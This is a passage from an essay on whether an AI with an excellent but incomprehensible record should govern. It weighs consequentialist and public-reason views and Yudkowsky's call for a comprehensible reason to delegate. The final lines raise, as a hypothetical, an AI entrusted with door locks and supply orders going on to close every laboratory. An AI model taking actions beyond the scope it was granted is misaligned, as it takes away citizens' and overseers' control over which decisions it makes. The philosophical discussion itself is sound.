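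The two views therefore recommend much the same thing to officials who don't know whether the closure was good. They differ more over an AI with a long record of excellent decisions whose reasons no human could follow. A consequentialist might let it govern if the record was good enough. Someone who thinks whoever holds power must give public reasons would say the AI shouldn't govern, because nobody could give citizens the explanations they are owed.

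Yudkowsky suggests a position between these. He could accept handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want "a comprehensible reason" for doing so. Similarly, citizens might vote to let an AI make certain decisions they couldn't follow if they understood and accepted the case for trusting it. They would need to know which decisions they were handing over. Putting an AI in charge of door locks and supply orders would not mean agreeing to let it close every laboratory in the country.
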